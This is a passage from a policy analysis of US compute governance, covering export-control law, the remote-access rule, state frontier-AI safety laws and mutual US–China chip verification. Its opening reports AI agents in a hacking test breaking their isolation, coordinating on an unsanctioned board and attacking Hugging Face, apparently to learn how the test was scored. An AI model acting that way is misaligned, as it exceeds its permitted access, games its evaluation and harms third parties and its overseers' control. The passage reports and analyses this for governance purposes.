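This gap matters more because American developers can also create severe risks. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

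The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so a headquarters test would never have singled it out. The incident shows that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to whether its systems will stay under control, though one incident doesn't show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones.

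A threshold for training runs would not have been enough either. The agents were running in a test, so an overseer who received only training reports might have known that OpenAI had a powerful model but not that its isolation was weak. Under the 2024 reporting proposal, BIS would have asked about test results and what the company did about them, but it would have received the answers quarterly, and this attack took three days.

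*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary published soon after the intrusion, criticizes the main response to it, which was to treat it as a lesson without passing any new law. The commentary supports the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on the most advanced AI models that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had just introduced.

### What the existing powers are for

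The tools in the Texas example rest on three older statutes, and Congress wrote none of them with loss of control in mind.

BIS's export rules depend mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes the act as the main authority for controlling exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The act's purposes include limiting other countries' military potential, preventing the spread of weapons, preserving American military superiority and carrying out foreign policy. Its controls mostly concern goods that leave the United States.

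The Act does apply to some activities inside the United States. It covers certain activities of US persons "wherever located", but only those related to such things as nuclear devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or foreign military and intelligence services. BIS could therefore require a licence if the Texas company helped a foreign intelligence service. The covered activities do not include training a general-purpose model for American customers.

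The 2024 cloud proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Under that law, a president can declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and then regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This description fits foreign hackers renting American servers well, but not a model that escapes its developer's control in Texas, because that threat originates in the United States. The government might cite a foreign investor in the company, but it would still have to explain how the threat came from abroad. The president must also renew each emergency every year, so the law is better suited to temporary threats than to a permanent inspection system.

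The Defense Production Act of 1950, the basis of the 2024 reporting proposal, is the only one of these laws that plainly covers ordinary training in Texas. It lets the government demand information from American companies to assess whether industry can support national defence, and BIS used it for its 2024 survey of AI developers. But this power doesn't let the government stop a training run. The questions must also have some connection to defence, which is easy to show for a model the armed forces might buy but harder for one that its developer uses only for its own research. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically.

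### The dispute over remote access

BIS's authority is uncertain even over data centres abroad. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding, supported by BIS's own guidance, that providing computing power was not an export.

In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had advocated the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. BIS later issued its rule without the bill, which The Standard reported was still pending two weeks afterward, in early December. In an unusual statement, BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as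 a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

The best argument for the rule is that BIS is still regulating hardware. It has long been able to refuse a shipment because of how the buyer plans to use the goods, and the 2018 Act treats a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. On that reading, BIS can require a licence for chips on their way to Frankfurt, or for chips already there if their operator takes on a large Chinese customer.

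The argument is harder to make when a data centre keeps serving a customer it had before the rule. Its operator needs a licence within 90 days, even though it ships nothing and has changed nothing. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that makes such a licence necessary. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from many of the usual procedures for challenging agency decisions. A company's first chance to argue the point might come when BIS tries to penalise it.

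Congress could remove most of this doubt by enacting the *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill. It would let BIS control remote access, defined as a foreign person using a network to access a controlled item from another location. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

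This definition does not require the chips to be abroad, so BIS could regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in Texas, which the November rule does not cover. The bill would not affect an American company training its model on the same chips, because that company is not a foreign person. Congress could include it with a one-line change, replacing "foreign person" with "any person". But that would turn an export agency into a general regulator of computing without giving it a safety purpose or any instructions about what to check.

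Other pending measures also focus on China. The Korea Times reports that the White House added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, which suggests that officials still saw value in a vote by Congress. The updated bill would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Laws based on compute and company size

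Several safety laws could cover the Texas company whatever its nationality. The table lists the main duties of a developer that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and sells its model in all three places.

| Law | What brings a developer under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
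| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tests, after amendments | Publish a similar plan; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP, with no revenue test | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model; reduce severe risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI safety law, SB 315.

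The revenue test leaves a gap in the state laws. At $2 per chip-hour, the Texas run would cost about $1.4 billion, which a new company with generous investors and no sales could pay. Under SB 53, this company would still have to report critical incidents and publish some information when it released the model, but it would not have to publish a risk plan or tell the state about risks from internal use. A developer's training budget would be a better test than its revenue.

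The EU's AI Act has a different gap. It applies when a developer puts its model on the EU market, so the Texas company could avoid it by keeping the model for its own research. A model used only internally can still be dangerous, as OpenAI's agents were before anyone had bought access to them.

It is also unclear whether a developer would have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face to California. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Without casualties or catastrophic damage, an incident qualifies only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that broke into another company during a hacking test met those conditions.

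The FRONTIER Act would set federal duties for AI developers that vary with the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's office says the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois safety laws under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

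The discussion draft that preceded the bill in June would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies that failed to comply could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day. Oversight would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. The audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

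Lau and colleagues report that by November Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

### Using export records to check developers

Under current laws, a regulator starts from the developer's own figure for its training compute. A developer that understates the figure might escape the rules altogether, so the regulator would want another source to check it against.

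BIS has no records of the chips at the Texas site because nobody exported them from the United States. It has more records on American companies that build abroad. Suppose a developer tells California that it trained its new model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, but BIS's monthly reports show that the developer has received 100,000 H100s in Johor, which could complete a 10^26 run in about 29 days. The reports would not prove the statement false, but they would give California a good reason to ask for the training logs.

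But California has no right to see those reports. The 2018 Act bars the public release of information from licence applications, required reports and investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Federal agencies can share such information to enforce export controls, but checking a safety declaration is a different purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives would extend the same protection to records about remote access.

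Congress has much better access. A clause quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) entitles the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee to any information BIS has collected under the export laws. This right is not always easy to exercise, and the committee complained in the same letter that BIS had not produced what it wanted. The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks (2025) announced that he and Senator Elizabeth Warren had used the Act to demand records about planned chip sales to China. BIS must now report to Congress yearly on certain licence applications and end-use checks, although Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that committees could already request this information.

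In November 2026 the House committee published confidential licensing records. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* says that American companies had applied over six months to ship more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese groups, and that BIS had approved 879,868. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that two of the companies named in Nvidia's applications were fake.

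According to Lau and colleagues, none of the approved chips had shipped by May. An overseer who counted licensed chips as installed when measuring computing power would have overstated the total by nearly 880,000. A safety regulator would therefore need delivery records as well as licences.

On the day the committee released its documents, California's attorney general, whose office also enforces SB 53, subpoenaed Nvidia for information on whether its chips had reached China and whether it had misled investors and the public. The subpoena did not concern model safety, but a regulator with suitable powers could similarly demand sellers' invoices, which would cover chips sold in Texas as well as those sent to Johor. Some of the invoices would have to come from server builders and distributors.

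### What Congress would have to change

A separate safety statute would be a better way to close the gap than a wider definition of "export". It could reuse BIS's forms and some of its staff, but it would need several provisions that export law lacks:

- **Coverage by compute.** The same duties would apply above a set amount of compute, wherever the developer has its headquarters and wherever it keeps its chips. They would cover large internal tests and deployments as well as training.
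- **Domestic chip records.** Sellers would report large deliveries inside the United States, perhaps from 10,000 H100s upwards, and owners would report resales and moves. The registry in the June amendment would be a useful model.
- **Permission to share.** BIS could pass relevant records to the safety regulator, and the regulator could pass what it needed to states, with penalties for leaks.
- **Power to act.** Officials could enter a site, question staff, order tests and suspend a run if they found a serious danger. A court could review the order quickly.

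The statute would also have to name severe harm from AI, including loss of control, as a reason for using these powers. Otherwise a company could argue that officials were misusing a law about defence supplies or foreign threats.

BIS needs special rules for foreign buyers because it cannot easily sue them, whereas American developers already answer to American courts. That is a good reason for an export agency to concentrate on foreigners, but a less persuasive one for exempting American developers from safety rules, because a lawsuit usually begins after the harm.

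Inspections would be legally harder to require domestically. A buyer in Malaysia accepts a visit as a condition of a licence, but a company in Texas needs no licence, and the Constitution protects it from unreasonable searches. Congress could give a domestic regulator similar leverage by allowing sellers to deliver very large numbers of chips only to registered buyers that had agreed to inspections. This would work for future purchases, but for the 325,000 chips already in the Texas data centre, the regulator would need a duty that applied directly to their owner.

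## Whether China would accept the checks

An agreement to limit dangerous AI development would need checks that both the American and Chinese governments trusted. Even if Congress put the Texas data centre under inspection, the Chinese government would not have to believe the results. American officials and researchers developed many of the existing tools to keep advanced chips away from China, and the Chinese authorities have already treated one of these tools as a threat.

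### Nvidia's summons in 2025

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. In a statement that appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as already mature. The regulator also told Nvidia to submit supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

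Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors allowing remote access or control, Qian (2025) reported the next day in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. In a later statement, Nvidia also ruled out kill switches and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer points out that timing a chip's reply requires neither. But the regulator had asked about tracking as well as remote control. The operator of a data centre in Shanghai might object to sharing its chips' approximate location with an American server, even if nobody could switch them off.

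By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice also helped Chinese chipmakers, so security may not have been the only motive. A Chinese regulator was already citing the central idea of the Chip Security Act against an American product, although Congress had not passed the act.

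### What officials and researchers have said since

Chinese officials have since objected mainly to American trade restrictions and the reach of American law. In April 2026, after a House committee approved several export-control bills, the Commerce Ministry complained that Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Global Times' *China to closely follow progress of relevant legislation, carefully assess its impact*. In July Beijing denounced a plan to add three measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). By November the Senate's version of that bill included the Chip Security Act.

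Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the remote-access rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the use of one country's law against conduct in another. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that he also accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries. Rules that China had helped to write might address that complaint, but more accurate location checks would not.

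Chinese researchers have been more open to cooperation, though mostly on subjects other than these checks. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, senior figures rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow frontier development. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, as saying that "development is paramount". Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted mandatory incident reporting and a common definition of an AI accident.

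These proposals allow for a safety agreement, but they don't require anyone to locate a chip. A compute limit would be harder to agree on because Gao and Gong oppose a general slowdown. Without some kind of limit, neither government would have a reason to let the other count its chips.

### How the tools' origin could disqualify them

When BIS uses a location check, it trusts the chip's maker but not its owner. A reply signed with the chip's secret key is good evidence as long as Nvidia has kept the key from the owner.

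China could not rely on the checks to confirm that 100,000 Nvidia chips were at a declared site in Ohio if the American government had obtained copies of the chips' keys at the factory. A few ordinary computers in Ohio could use those keys to reply in place of the chips, which could be training a secret model in Nevada. The replies would arrive quickly and carry valid signatures, so the chips would pass the check even though they were elsewhere. American inspectors would face the same problem if Huawei supplied the keys for chips in China.

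Years of success against smugglers would not settle whether China would accept the checks. A smuggler has to extract a key from a finished chip, whereas a government might get a copy from the manufacturer. China would also have to trust the times recorded by American landmark servers.

China would also have to consider what else the United States could do with the data. A list of China's largest AI sites, with the number of chips at each, would help an intelligence service choose whom to recruit or hack, and could help a military choose targets in a war. Scher and Thiergart say one advantage of on-chip checks is that they may reveal only a chip's general location, but that advantage is lost if the same agreement requires a registry of street addresses.

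Smuggled chips are a more immediate problem, because declaring them would help Washington tighten the export controls that Chinese officials oppose. If China declared all its chips, American investigators would have the serial numbers of the smuggled ones and could trace the sellers.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a case in which the United States might not need China's cooperation. If strong export controls and tight security around model weights preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier development through domestic law, at least for a time. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that some Americans prefer this outcome and that better tracking is meant to bring it about.

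### Chips that no American tool can see

Location checks on Nvidia's chips would also miss the 572,000 AI accelerators that Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If each had half the performance of an H100, together they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about ten days at 40 per cent utilisation. If each had a quarter, the run would take about three weeks. Weak connections between the chips would make a real run slower, and Huawei's customers have spread the chips over many sites.

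Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each Huawei chip counts as half an H100, six months of Huawei's shipments would add about a seventh to that total. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips. Transformer mentioned reports in 2025 that China hoped to triple its AI chip production in 2026, though a production plan is weaker evidence than shipments.

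It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. China would probably have supported its own chip industry anyway, and the controls have also restricted the equipment that industry needs. But American chips are losing Chinese buyers even where Washington permits sales. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence. He attributes it to China's effort to build its own chips and technology, which he thinks is many years behind. Each chip bought from Huawei instead of Nvidia is one more that an overseer could check only with Chinese help.

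Scher and Thiergart note that a future agreement would need fewer governments to join if AI compute were concentrated in fewer countries. Washington could help by refusing export licences, which would keep large clusters out of many countries, but China would still have to take part.

### Verification between rivals

Governments have often accepted inspections by states they distrusted. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Each side's inspectors could see what left the other's plant, so neither government had to trust the other's declarations.

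Supporters of the export-control tools can argue that the tools' adversarial origins are an advantage, because a method that has survived forged papers and dummy servers should be more robust than one designed for honest companies. This argument is persuasive for physical inspections, since a Chinese inspector could expose a fake rack in Ohio with the same techniques an American inspector would use in Johor. It is weaker for tools whose evidence comes from a device that one side made.

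Ansari proposes a standard that both sides might be able to meet. Tampering with the hardware should leave traces that an inspector can find, but it would not have to be impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes this approach when it seals containers of nuclear material. A determined state can break a seal, but it then has to explain this to the inspectors. Ansari's standard would not reveal copied keys, so those would need a separate remedy.

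### Nuclear safeguards and supplier lists

Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who calls the chip controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The nuclear precedent is encouraging in one respect, because conditions first set by a supplier became a system of shared verification.

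In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel to other countries on condition that American inspectors could check they were not making weapons. From the 1960s it transferred much of this inspection work to the IAEA, with Japan among the first countries to agree. The 1968 treaty barred its members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards applied to the material. In 1974 a committee of suppliers published a "trigger list" of goods whose export would require the safeguards.

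In these cases, export controls helped make shared verification possible. Buyers accepted inspectors in exchange for reactors. A similar bargain for AI would let a country buy advanced chips if it admitted safety inspectors, which is roughly what the withdrawn BIS draft offered for medium-sized foreign projects. Washington has offered China much less. It will allow some H200 sales, but not as part of a safety agreement, and it bars the best chips.

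The nuclear embargo on India slowed its programme, but it also left a large part of that programme outside inspectors' view for more than thirty years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers tightened their rules and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India stayed outside the 1968 treaty and built its own reactors, many of them without international safeguards. Inspectors gained wider access only when the suppliers offered to trade again. In 2008 the group agreed to resume civilian trade, and India undertook to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards.

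China once denounced the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, but it joined the IAEA in 1984, the treaty in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. A government can evidently change its mind about a system its rivals built. However, the treaty recognised China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, with fewer inspection duties than Japan or Germany, and no American proposal on chips gives it comparable status.

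### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The closest historical parallel to the chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used it to agree on which technologies to withhold from the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. CoCom had no inspectors of its own. Its members sometimes allowed the export of a large computer to a communist state if Western staff could visit the machine and check its use, but those staff reported only to the supplying side.

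CoCom's export controls operated alongside US-Soviet arms verification without obviously helping or blocking it. In 1987 the American public learned that Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. That December, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had its own inspections and declarations, unrelated to CoCom. The two governments could negotiate about missiles separately from trade.

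Some Chinese researchers would like to separate AI safety from trade in the same way. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that leaving chip exports to other meetings might improve the atmosphere of AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Separating the two could work well for incident reports or methods of testing models, but it would be much harder for an agreement on compute, because inspectors would count the same chips that the United States refuses to sell.

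CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and included Russia, a former target of the controls, as a founding member. Its members agree on lists of controlled goods and tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but each government decides for itself what to license. The arrangement provides for no inspections, and China is not a member. Changes to the lists require consensus, and since 2022 Russia has been able to hold them up. An AI agreement would therefore have to create inspection rights explicitly, and it would need a way to update its technical lists when one member objected.

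### Changes that could make a check mutual

China could put its own landmark server in its consulate in Chicago, about 450 km from the data centres around Columbus, Ohio. Light would take at least 4.5 milliseconds to make the round trip through a straight fibre. A signed reply in 6 milliseconds would put the chip within 600 km of Chicago, or 900 km if the verifier allowed for radio links. The United States could do the same from its embassy in Beijing for sites in Inner Mongolia. Each side would then rely on its own clock. A neutral country could run extra landmarks where neither side had a suitable building.

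This solves the problem of falsified times but not of copied keys. Each chip would have to generate its key internally, where the manufacturer could not read it, and the other side would need evidence that the design worked as claimed. Chips selected for random return would also have to go to a neutral laboratory, because an American owner who sent a B200 to the Chinese consulate would be giving China a chip that the controls are meant to withhold.

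Engineers from both countries could read the firmware's source code, compile it independently and compare the result with what the chip reports running. Ansari cites a proposal to use open designs that anyone can examine, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for a separate security processor beside the AI chip. Every update could also require both governments' signatures. That would stop either government from adding a kill switch alone, but it would also let either delay an urgent fix.

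An open design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, so inspectors could choose security processors at random and take them apart. If 100 out of 10,000 had been secretly altered, destroying 300 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only ten had been altered, the chance would be about 26 per cent. Missing those ten would matter much more if one could attack the rest of the network than if each could hide only its own chip.

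China could hardly accept checks on its AI sites under the June amendment to the defence bill, which would not require the same checks in the United States. Nuclear history offers a precedent for equal duties. West Germany and Japan feared that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not require it. Equal duties on AI sites would have to cover both Huawei's chips and those that American companies such as Google design for themselves.

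An agreement could bar inspectors from sharing their findings with export enforcers and grant an amnesty for smuggled chips that China declared by a certain date. Members of Congress who have spent years trying to stop smuggling would find an amnesty hard to accept, but without one China would have a strong reason to hide those chips.

Encryption could reduce how much each side has to reveal. Suppose China declares 200 sites, locks each entry with a different digital key and gives the whole list to the inspectors. They choose ten entries at random, and China unlocks only those. A sound design would prevent China from altering the other 190 afterwards. If ten of the 200 entries were false, one round would have about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and opening 50 entries would raise this to about 95 per cent. The inspectors would still need other evidence to find a site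 that was not on the list.

A government would lose less secrecy by declaring its largest data centres than its small ones, because outsiders can already find many of the large ones.

The quickest mutual check might be physical inspection, which doesn't rely on the chips' own security. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. This works for both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and neither government has to trust the other's keys. Inspections require much more access than a timed signal, however, and China may prefer to reveal the region where its chips are rather than the building. If a country refuses both checks, the other side can learn its position without needing a new chip.

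### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would begin talks on AI. Chinese and US teams first discussed it during economic and trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions compute limits or inspections.

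Bessent set out more practical aims before the leaders met again. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents.

An incident channel and chip checks would both help with safety, but a government can use the channel without proving anything about its chips. It can warn another government only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each country would first need to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. Even a reporting duty would not have helped during the week OpenAI took to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If the victim had been Chinese, the White House would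 have had little to tell Beijing until OpenAI made that link.

BIS issued the remote-access rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting at which AI chips and export controls remained a serious disagreement. Bessent said the leaders did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar, and a chip's location would not show whether an officer had approved a strike.

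It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way") that the two sides had set it for 27 November. In December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the Shenzhen summit.

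## What the China argument gains and costs politically

An American president could offer China mutual checks only if Congress kept funding the tools they require. So far, supporters have persuaded Congress mainly by arguing that these tools will keep the United States ahead of China. Some of those supporters work on AI safety and hope the tools will later have wider uses, but legislators who voted for them to compete with China may see no reason to inspect American laboratories.

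### The coalition and its reasons

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its House sponsors include Huizenga, Foster and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a letter about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek, Moolenaar wrote of national security and "the future of American AI dominance" (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026).

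Many of the researchers who made the technical case for location checks come from AI safety. Grunewald of IAPS, whose study with Avellar looks ahead to international agreements on AI, explained the method to Transformer. In the same article, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns about extreme risks from AI, said Nvidia's own documentation showed that its chips already held the necessary key. The article disclosed that FLI also helps fund Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, though this doesn't show that the money influenced the article.

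Safety campaigners have mostly argued for chip controls by citing concerns about China rather than AI safety. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* comes from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaigning arm of a group that works on severe risks from AI. It cites the Chinese military's use of American chips, the tracking of Uyghurs, and the United States' 75 per cent share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, compared with China's 15 per cent. It names no donors and does not mention loss of control of AI. The campaigners may well believe both the China argument and the safety argument, but a senator persuaded by the first has agreed only to keep chips away from China.

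Conservative think tanks make a similar case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025) argues that reliable checks would let American companies sell AI technology more aggressively around the world. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary that the Heritage Foundation republished, argues that the country with the most advanced processors can train the most sophisticated models.

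Some companies also stood to gain from tighter controls. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. When the bill failed, Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* counted some of Nvidia's largest customers among the losers.

The bills mostly follow the same reasoning. None of the main duties in the Chip Security Act depends on what a model can do. The Remote Access Security Act is a little broader. Its test of a serious risk to national security could cover a dangerous model, but only one that a foreign company trained.

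### Votes, money and working technology

The China argument has produced large majorities for export-control bills. Only 22 House members voted against the Remote Access Security Act, and nobody on the House Foreign Affairs Committee opposed the Chip Security Act. Congress has passed no comparable law on the safety of frontier models. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for limits on AI development and said she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She could count on the committee's Republicans to support keeping American AI from the Chinese military, but not to support limits on AI development.

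Funding for BIS is less certain than the votes, because only Congress can grant the budget the administration requested. The Business Times writes that both parties still think the agency has too few experts.

The technology has advanced further. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a location check for the H100 that a small team of generalist engineers built in a few weeks with ready-made software. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on officials to explore such checks. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company funded itself, followed within months.

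Nvidia's position changed greatly in November 2026. Gizmodo reported that the company, while fighting the GAIN AI Act, had accused the act's supporters of "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". As late as October 2026, it dismissed the known diversion of controlled products as insignificant compared with the capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In early November, The Korea Times relayed a report that Nvidia was among the strongest lobbyists against limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

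On 30 November, Nvidia backed a law giving BIS explicit authority over remote access and made some foreign cloud providers use its location tool. It also signalled that it might support government limits on exports to American adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls "a notable shift". In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) adds that the company has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board has a new committee on national security and export controls.

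These concessions are useful to an overseer, but Nvidia made them under pressure and could go back on them once the inquiry ends.

### The Nvidia inquiry and the defence bill

Supporters of tighter controls had lost in Congress the previous year. Sponsors of the GAIN AI Act had framed it as "America first" to appeal to the White House, but White House officials urged Congress to reject it in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reports that congressional negotiators then left the act out of the annual defence bill.

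By July 2026 the Chip Security Act and two other bills were in the Senate's version of the next one, according to *Tech* (2026), a press report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to countries such as China. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China.

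The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three bills, so they had substantial support more than three months before the Nvidia scandal. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill that month because of its cost and the war with Iran, not because of the chip provisions.

The scandal began on 29 October, when The New York Times reported on Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the smuggling allegations. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denied it, and Huang said he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information.

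Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him by 23 November after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. He testified to the Senate as chief executive on 3 December, according to his written statement.

Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO increased the pressure on Congress. Cotton called for the Chip Security Act to pass, and Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic speaker of the House, asked for "ironclad" provisions in the defence bill, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. The current Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, also supported chip restrictions. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies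 to the Entity List the day Nvidia reinstated Huang.

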